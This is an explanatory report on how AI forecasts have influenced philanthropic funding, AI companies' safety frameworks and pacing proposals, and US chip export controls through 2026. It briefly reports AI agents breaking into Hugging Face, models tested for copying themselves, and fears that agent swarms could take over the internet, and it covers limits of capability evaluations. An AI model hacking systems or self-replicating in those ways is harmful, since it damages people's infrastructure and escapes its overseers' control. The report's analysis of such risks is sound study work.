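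Some people thought the money did harm. One grant under the benchmarks call gave Princeton University $1,045,620 to test how well AI agents do software engineering. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two grants advanced AI's abilities because they went to professors who were themselves developing agents. The tournament could therefore have changed the foundation's spending without improving it.

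### The dispute over paying for forecasts

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (April 2026), Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction website Manifold, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Abramovitch saw no clear case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, while donors to other causes can point to hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria and AI bills that have passed.

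Abramovitch compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it could solve. Abramovitch argued that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but it has gone to websites and software. Abramovitch suspects that donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of their culture.

Rosenberg responded that much of the institute's influence is confidential. According to Rosenberg, the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to add as models improve, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at US and UK agencies. The public examples included the benchmarks call, research that Coefficient Giving had commissioned for its grantmaking, and citations in the International AI Safety Report and the press.

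Rosenberg thought the fair comparison was public-goods research, such as the work of the website Our World in Data or the think tank GovAI, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. Because governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, it seemed reasonable to him to spend a small fraction of that on better information.

Rosenberg also conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute had not yet identified whom to trust instead. He said it had struggled to match conditional forecasts to what decision-makers needed, and that few of its experts shared the AI companies' expectations of dramatic change. The impact, he said, was "far from the dream" he had long had for forecasting.

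Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the confidential cases. Abramovitch accepted that benefits can be diffuse, but wanted the institute to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely the forecast had made that decision.

Other people raised different points:

- The best concrete example came from the manager of Lighthaven, a conference centre in California, who had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuation and to decide how many emergency supplies to buy. Abramovitch called it one of the best defences of forecasting but did not change position. It is a real decision with a trigger fixed in advance, though it has nothing to do with AI.
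- A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, denied Abramovitch's statement that it had received millions in grants. Most of its income came from clients who wanted forecasts for their own decisions. This person agreed that donors had spent too much on platforms and research, and thought they had neglected the work of applying forecasts inside institutions.
- Several people argued that forecasting helps to find talent. A lawyer, for example, got work with the research group Epoch AI after doing well on Metaculus. Abramovitch guessed that fewer than 25 people had gained roles this way.
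- One commenter blamed the questions. People enjoy forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2027, but a funder would get more use from a forecast of whether a particular research project will work, and outside forecasters rarely have the information to make one.

### Numbers and scenarios

The argument was partly about what counts as forecasting. Abramovitch mostly meant the kind Tetlock made popular, in which many people give probabilities for precisely worded questions and are later scored on their answers. Lifland agreed that this kind had a weak record so far. He was more enthusiastic about long, reasoned work such as his group's *AI 2027* and the foundation's own reports, whose main value is a new way of thinking about the problem rather than a particular number.

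Cotra's report is good evidence for Lifland's view. Its headline date now looks about twenty years too late, but its method was useful to people who disagreed with the date. Kokotajlo has said that his arguments for early dates build on Cotra's work. The report also forecast the cost of large training runs better than the tournament did. In 2020 Cotra expected a company to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. One participant told Yudkowsky that in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030.

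Scenarios are harder to check, though, because people can call one roughly right whatever happens. Abramovitch expects *AI 2027* to prove far too aggressive and to make its supporters look as if they raised a false alarm. Lifland shares the worry but thinks many readers will judge the scenario by whether events are moving in its direction.

Lifland also runs a yearly survey in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress one year ahead. He uses it to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to find out who forecasts well. He doesn't expect anyone to base a decision directly on its answers. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and still considered running it a borderline decision.

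### What would settle it

Abramovitch puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000, so $100 million could have saved about 20,000 children. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and by that standard forecasting would only have to prevent ten deaths to justify the same spending. People who agreed on every fact could therefore call the grants a success by the government's standard or a failure by Abramovitch's.

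They might also disagree about extreme risks. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one in 400,000 would save 20,000 lives on average. People who accept calculations like this can easily justify the spending. Abramovitch distrusts such calculations because people are bad at estimating very small probabilities, and nobody could observe a change that small.

Progress would be easiest on the confidential cases. An independent reviewer could sign the agreement that Abramovitch offered to sign, and compare what each decision-maker planned before and after seeing the forecast. The institute already shares such cases with its funders, but the funders have a stake in having chosen well. The reviewer would also have to judge whether any change was an improvement. One critic suspected that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made AI companies' safety policies worse.

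A foundation could also run an experiment on its own decisions. Its staff could rank a set of proposals, receive forecasts for a randomly chosen half, and then rank the full set again. If the rankings moved no more for the proposals with forecasts than for the others, the forecasts would have had no effect on the choices. Finding out whether any changes were improvements would take years, because someone would have to follow up the projects. The experiment would also miss slower effects, such as a new idea that spreads through a field.

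By the time of the dispute, Coefficient Giving had closed its dedicated forecasting fund, though it still planned to pay for forecasting through other programmes. One defender of forecasting estimated that the foundation had granted about $50 million to the field over nearly a decade. The foundation may have closed the fund because it had lost confidence in forecasting, or because it wanted each forecast to serve a particular programme. The second reason would partly answer Abramovitch's complaint.

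### Other funders

There is much less evidence that forecasts have changed what other funders pay for. In 2015 Elon Musk paid for most of a grant programme on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy also contributed. Open Philanthropy describes Musk's gift as part of the increased attention that followed *Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

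Most of the evidence on governments concerns their attention to AI forecasts rather than their spending. Rosenberg lists presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI testing centre and Britain's science ministry, but names no research budget that changed as a result. A 2017 report on diplomacy for Finland's foreign ministry cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but the citation is not evidence that Finland changed its research spending.

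The Swift Centre's clients include AI companies and a British minister's team. These clients are better evidence of demand, because organisations that pay for advice usually expect to use it, though some buy it to support a decision they have already made.

Investors can act on a forecast most directly. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, advisers to Open Philanthropy earned unusually high returns by betting their own money that AI would progress faster than the markets expected. Their view was much like the one in the foundation's reports. High returns in a single boom could also be luck, however.

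## Do forecasts shape what AI companies do?

AI companies sometimes pay for forecasts about their own decisions. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect measurable signs of a race between AI developers. According to the model's system card, a report on its risks, OpenAI feared that a race would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release another six months would slow the race, as would publicizing the model less than GPT-3.

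Partly because it feared a race, OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, but it did not delay the release by another six months. It described the release as a balance between limiting risks, allowing useful applications and learning from how people used the model. It also doubted that quiet publicity would make much difference when a model offered something new that anyone could use.

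It is hard to tell whether this forecast affected OpenAI's decision, though few decision-makers get a causal forecast about their own choice. OpenAI didn't give the size of the predicted effects or say when the forecasters reported, so their answers may have helped to justify waiting the first six months or may have come too late. A company can also believe such a forecast and still reject the delay, because everyone benefits from a slower race but most of the losses fall on the company that waits.

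In its charter, which the system card quotes, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a forecast that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would largely judge for itself whether a rival had such odds.

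In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers published tests of dangerous abilities in AI models, such as hacking and copying themselves to other computers, and asked professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would pass them. Most of the predicted dates fell roughly between 2025 and 2029. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that this was about right for hacking. But the researchers did not tie any decision to the dates, and a company that had planned to have its safeguards ready in 2029 would have been three years late.

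### Forecasts inside safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, which California now requires of the largest developers. These frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Because companies can't test a model continuously during development, they rely on a forecast that a model well below a threshold at one test won't pass it before the next. The margin they leave for error is called a buffer.

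The first versions of the three frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, based the gap between tests on effective computation, the measure in Cotra's forecast. OpenAI planned to test whenever it doubled, Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind whenever it grew sixfold. The companies have since revised their frameworks, but the original numbers show how much depends on the speed of progress. The table compares the 3.6-fold yearly growth that she expected with the actual 10.7-fold:

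| Test after effective computation grows | Months between tests at Cotra's rate | Months between tests at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 4-fold | 13 | 7 |
| 6-fold | 17 | 9 |

A rule like this requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, which leaves staff less time to run each test and prepare safeguards. The rule fails if a fourfold increase brings a bigger jump in ability than the company expected. Tests on fixed dates don't become more frequent as progress speeds up, so if progress doubles in speed, as much will happen in the six months between tests as used to happen in a year.

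Buffers also depend on other assumptions. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators have to assume that weaker warning signs always appear before a dangerous ability, and that the gap between them is large enough for a test to fall inside it. Developers may also build only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous, too few to show that the method works. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that the warning sign and the dangerous ability could appear together if they have the same cause. Thorough testing could still catch a sudden jump in ability before release, which helps against misuse as long as nobody steals the model. It helps less if the model does damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

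OpenAI relied on an unstated forecast of this kind when it released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, had tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. It didn't test the final version, which, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), had improvements relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI was in effect predicting that these improvements wouldn't change the result.

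Thresholds can also be hard to apply after the fact. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and didn't think it adequately supported the conclusion that this risk was very low, partly because the argument relied on a survey of staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

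METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the early warning threshold. When an estimate is this uncertain, a company has a lot of room to decide whether its models have crossed a threshold it set.

Independent forecasters may have influenced the thresholds companies set in their scaling policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said the institute's confidential work had informed these policies.

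### Ordering computing power

AI companies also bet on forecasts when they order computing power, because they have to reserve chips, buildings and electricity long before they know how many customers they will have. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, May 2026) estimated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

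Those rates imply very different orders for computing power. Suppose a company needs $50 billion of computing power this year to serve its customers. It will need $175 billion next year if demand grows 3.5-fold and $500 billion if demand grows tenfold. The company takes in $1.50 for each dollar of computing power that customers use and nothing for unused capacity.

| Order | Profit if demand grows 3.5-fold | Profit if demand grows tenfold |
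|---|---|---|
| $175 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | −$238 billion | $250 billion |

At even odds, the small order earns $88 billion on average and the large one only $6 billion. The large order is better only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two-thirds, and even then it might bankrupt the company. But if the company could resell unused capacity for 60 cents on the dollar, the large order would be better whenever that chance was above 44%. The resale price can matter as much as the demand forecast, but it is likely to collapse just when the company needs to sell, because other companies would be selling too.

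In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive says he expects extremely capable AI within a few years, and the interview discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power for a company that believes this. By the numbers above, a company could think rapid growth more likely than not and still sensibly place the smaller order. Modest orders are therefore weak evidence that executives don't believe their own forecasts, while very large orders are better evidence that they do, since a mistake would cost them so much.

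Orders also affect whether the forecast comes true. Todd points out that revenue pays for more computing power, which keeps the cycle going. If every company based its orders on a forecast of slow growth, AI progress would probably be slower for that reason alone.

### The case for slowing down

In 2026 several companies used forecasts to argue for slower progress. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter. In its statement, it predicted that AI may one day speed up its own development so much that the world will have to slow it down (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee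 Open Letter*). The prediction has no date, probability or trigger, so nobody could use it to tell when slowing down should start.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

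METR was inside Anthropic at the time, measuring how much the company had sped up. From 12 August to 29 October, its team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

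The choice of method matters more than that interval suggests. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks with clear answers, which are easier to score than most real work. Anthropic's staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own jobs, but METR gave this little weight because someone who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results.

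All these figures describe the present. METR's main public statement about the future was that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted other details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show rivals how to go faster.

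*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

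Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to forecast what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Median delay |
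|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The training delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. The 60- to 90-day figures rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The forecasters want a much longer slowdown, although they rate Amodei's proposal as helpful. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude will come before the danger is extreme, in which case the waits would add up to at most 12 weeks.

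### Whether the forecasts caused the positions

Anthropic gave the White House early dates in March 2025, but Amodei did not call for a slowdown until 18 months later. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His forecast therefore mattered more once he believed the extra time could be put to good use.

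The Hugging Face incident probably affected the timing more than any forecast did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told interviewers that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that companies might have to slow down so that society could adapt. METR published its assessment eight weeks after the September call, so the assessment can't explain the call, but Amodei could already see much of the same internal data.

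David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic would gain from a rule that stopped rivals from overtaking it while it slowed down. Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before he published the plan, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

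Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually want to block stricter state laws and limit its legal liability. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and liability to stay as it is. A wait would also set Anthropic back considerably, because it relies heavily on its own models for research. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the forecast could still be correct. The redactions are a bigger problem, because they prevent the public from checking evidence for a policy the company itself is proposing.

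Competition seems to have influenced the size of Anthropic's voluntary steps more than the forecast did. Someone who thought AI agents might be able to take over the internet by the following autumn would presumably want to delay that by more than a few weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is also why he wants governments to impose the longer wait on everyone. Jurkovic instead urges campaigners to press the companies directly. Amodei says Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary, but he hasn't said what evidence would make it necessary.

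## How have AGI timelines entered national security and export control policy?

Amodei wants governments to slow every company down together. American law doesn't bind companies in China, but the US government can limit the computing power they get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends partly on when powerful AI arrives.

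### How the value of chip controls depends on the date

Chip controls slow the growth of a country's chip stock but don't remove the chips it already owns, so a gap takes time to open. They also give the country a reason to build its own chip industry, which may eventually close the gap.

Suppose a rival starts with 100 units of computing power. Without controls, it could import 100 more in the first year, and its imports would grow by 50% a year. With controls on chips, it can add only what its own factories make, which is 20 units in the first year and doubles every year. If the controls also cover chipmaking machines, the factories' output grows by only 50% a year.

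| Time until AI becomes decisive | Rival's stock without controls | With controls on chips | With controls on chips and chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 125 | 105 (−16%) | 105 (−16%) |
| 1 year | 200 | 120 (−40%) | 120 (−40%) |
| 3 years | 575 | 240 (−58%) | 195 (−66%) |
| 5 years | 1,419 | 720 (−49%) | 364 (−74%) |
| 8 years | 5,026 | 5,200 (+3%) | 1,085 (−78%) |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people on both sides can appeal to the same date. If AGI is months away, the rival will mostly use chips it already has, and new controls come too late to matter much. If it is about three years away, the rival has no time to build a chip industry, and controls work well. If it is eight years away, controls on chips alone may have done nothing except create a competitor for Nvidia, while controls on chipmaking machines may have left the rival very far behind. For anyone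 who expects AGI late, the main question is how fast the rival's factories can improve, which an AGI forecast doesn't predict.

The expected date of AGI matters even more for a single sale. If the rival buys 100 extra units in year two, it has 42% more computing power in year three but only 2% more in year eight. Someone who expects AGI within three years should therefore object to the sale much more strongly than someone who expects it later. Someone expecting it later might even favour the sale if cheap imports would discourage the rival from building factories.

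Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. Labenz thought export controls would limit Chinese AI at least until the earliest forecast dates for AGI. He was less sure they would still do so if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might be able to build a chip industry in five years.

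Labenz also worried that the controls could provoke China, as the American oil embargo helped push Japan towards attacking Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that people who make this argument usually also claim that the controls don't work, which he saw as deeply in tension with it. But both claims can be true at different times. In the example, chip controls reduce the rival's computing power by more than half in year three and not at all by year eight. A government that expected AI to be decisive in year three would have a motive to act rashly, while one that expected it in year eight could wait. Sullivan's better answers were that he had seen no sign that China meant to go to war over chips, and that a ban on the best chips is much narrower than an oil embargo.

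All of this assumes a decisive moment, and there may not be one. Labenz pointed out that defenders of the controls had changed their goal over time, from keeping chips out of advanced weapons to stopping China from training leading models. By 2025 Lennart Heim, a prominent analyst of the controls, hoped that the United States could at least run ten times as many AI workers as China. A weapons programme may need few chips, but AI workers across a whole economy would use every chip a country has, year after year, so a lead in chips would be useful at any date.

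### From Sullivan's speech to the diffusion rule

Three weeks before the controls began, Jake Sullivan gave the reasoning for them (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Emily Kilcrease described this as a change from staying a generation or two ahead of Chinese competitors to trying to freeze them in place (*Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*).

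Sullivan didn't mention AGI. His only time horizon was "the coming decade", in which he expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter more than other technologies. A government can want the largest possible lead without a forecast, because if it can't tell when a technology will become decisive, it has a reason to be ahead at every date. But the example above shows that the policy that produces the largest lead in year three may not do so in year eight.

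The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated them a year later. Thea Kendler, one of the officials who announced the rules, said that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The Chinese government had set that target itself, and it concerned AI generally rather than AGI specifically.

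In the 2025 interview, Sullivan said the controls were originally meant to avoid helping a serious competitor gain a military or intelligence advantage. Large language models later changed his view of which technologies the government should protect. So by his account, AI progress shaped the later controls more than the first ones.

Sullivan also said that while in office he treated the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility". He had asked the heads of the leading AI companies, sceptical technologists, investors and academics, and didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030 because well-informed people disagreed. His approach is close to that of Sarma and colleagues, who recommend preparing for an early AGI without first agreeing on its probability.

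His account may be coloured by hindsight, since many more people in Washington were discussing short timelines by mid-2025, but a speech he gave in office offers some support for it. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, told students at the National War College that the "sheer speed" of AI development set it apart from earlier technologies. However, he could have believed that AI was moving fast without having a view about when it would matter most.

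The Biden administration's broadest chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came closest to having a timeline. BIS issued it in January 2025, requiring licenses for advanced chips worldwide and placing new controls on the weights of some advanced models. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the world fell in between. Each country in the middle group had a basic allowance of about 50,000 top chips for 2025 to 2027. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accept security conditions access to the best models and chips.

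An allowance that runs to 2027 implies that officials thought the next three years were especially important, or at least couldn't plan further ahead, but it doesn't show that they expected AGI by then.

Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, nearly four months into the next administration. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

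### People who argued from a date

Outside the rules themselves, several people have explicitly based their arguments on AGI arriving early. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that automated researchers might then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, so even a short lead could decide which country was dominant. He expected the US government to take over AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028.

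Aschenbrenner's forecast made him worry more about China stealing the leading AI companies' algorithms than about chip sales. He thought the algorithms could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. If AGI is three years away, a rival doesn't have time to build a chip industry, but it can still steal algorithms. A government that believed him would therefore put new funding into security at AI companies first.

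Ivanka Trump recommended the essay publicly, which shows that people near power read it. Whether it changed a decision is much harder to establish.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the first recommendation of its annual report to ask Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but did not say when it might arrive.

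The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction and came five months later, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because several commissioners had long favoured tougher competition with China. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report contained hardly any evidence that China's government was racing to AGI. This was the more serious problem because, as with the missile gap, the case for a crash programme depended on what the rival was doing, and the commission said much less about that than about what AGI might do.

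Congress didn't create the proposed Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a project to speed up science with AI. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but did not make acquiring AGI a goal.

Amodei gave the clearest version of the timing argument in a January 2025 essay on export controls and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just alarmed investors. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that the United States and China would both have such AI if China could get that many chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. Because AI could help build better AI, he thought they might turn a temporary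 lead into a lasting one.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which Amodei called only a possibility. If it holds, a two-year delay for China could be worth much more than the roughly two years of advantage it would otherwise give, and controls that fade by 2032 would still have been worthwhile. Amodei has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips, but Nvidia has at least as large an interest in the opposite policy.

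In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency, though he disliked the term AGI. Buchanan had worked on the export controls, so his view is good evidence that people in the White House held short timelines by the time they left. But he gave the interview six weeks after leaving office, and it doesn't show which measures would have been different if he had expected AGI in 2045.

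### The sales of 2025

The Trump administration's decisions in 2025 were more consistent with a later date for AGI, although officials rarely mentioned one. In April it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the existing limits. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, in return for 25%. By the measure BIS uses for its limits, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

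The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued in July that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Dependence takes years to build up and helps only in a long competition, so his argument depends on AGI being far off, though he didn't say so. On Amodei's timeline, China would be using the chips to train and run the decisive models before the dependence mattered, and he wanted the government to ban the H20 altogether.

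In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, had been wrong. He said the leading models were instead clustering at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

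Sacks's point about the clustering has held up fairly well. Amodei himself said in 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Krishnan's conclusion was much too strong, because most of the prominent short forecasts, including *AI 2027*, put the decisive changes in 2027 or later. A disappointing product in August 2025 could make those forecasts less likely to come true but couldn't refute them. Fourteen months later, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

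It isn't clear that these views caused the sales. The administration had reversed the H20 decision several weeks before Sacks and Krishnan posted their comments, so the two may have been defending a choice that officials had made for commercial reasons, or expressing a belief that had influenced it all along. The H200 decision came after the posts, but Nvidia had been lobbying for sales throughout, and the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue.

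Sullivan criticised the H20 decision because it contradicted the administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for denying China high-end computing power. Labenz asked about Trump's plans for huge data centres in the Gulf. He suggested that someone who took the shortest timelines seriously might refuse to allow a five-gigawatt site in Saudi Arabia, because a developer could start a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement there, outside American control. Sullivan agreed that companies should train the leading models in the United States. But he supported selling chips to the Gulf under security standards and within limits, mainly because he didn't want America to depend on the region for computing power as it once had for oil.

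### The rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each application for a sale to China on its merits instead of presuming refusal. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the exporter had to show that American customers wouldn't face delays. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the seller's shipments to customers in the United States.

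The reasons given for the rule are to keep America's technological superiority and protect its supply of chips, and they include no AGI date. The rule limits China to half as many H200s as American customers buy, which falls far short of preserving the largest possible lead, as Sullivan wanted. It ensures only that China gets fewer of these chips than America does, which is closer to the older policy of staying a certain distance ahead. If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could have bought a million, roughly the scale that Amodei had warned about.

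In November the administration tightened the rules again, this time for chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres and using them over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster, a new BIS rule in force since 19 November has two main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.
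- Anywhere in the world, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

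The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese companies from getting round existing controls. It contains no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and it uses "super intelligence" chips to mean advanced chips already on sale. Officials didn't argue that AGI was a year or two away, although that forecast would give a government good reason to restrict rented chips first. Renting is the quickest way for a country to add computing power, because somebody else has already built the data centre. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

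Observers offered political explanations for the rule. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called it the latest sign of how the "Jensen Huang saga", named after Nvidia's chief executive, was influencing the administration. Morrison Foerster mentioned worldwide attention to chips being diverted to China and predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's record. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule came out just as Trump was leaving to meet President Xi Jinping.

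A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) had kept a different control on hold until 10 January 2027. That control would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Tightening one control and suspending another in the same month looks more like bargaining and reaction to events than a plan built around an AGI timeline. Much of what officials know about AI progress is secret, though, so they may still have considered timelines when choosing which control to tighten.

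### Dates in American defence law and Chinese plans

Congress has asked for AGI forecasts more directly than the Bureau of Industry and Security has in any of its explanations of the chip export rules. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study the likely path of advanced AI, including approaches that could lead to AGI, assess rivals' progress, and recommend how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems.

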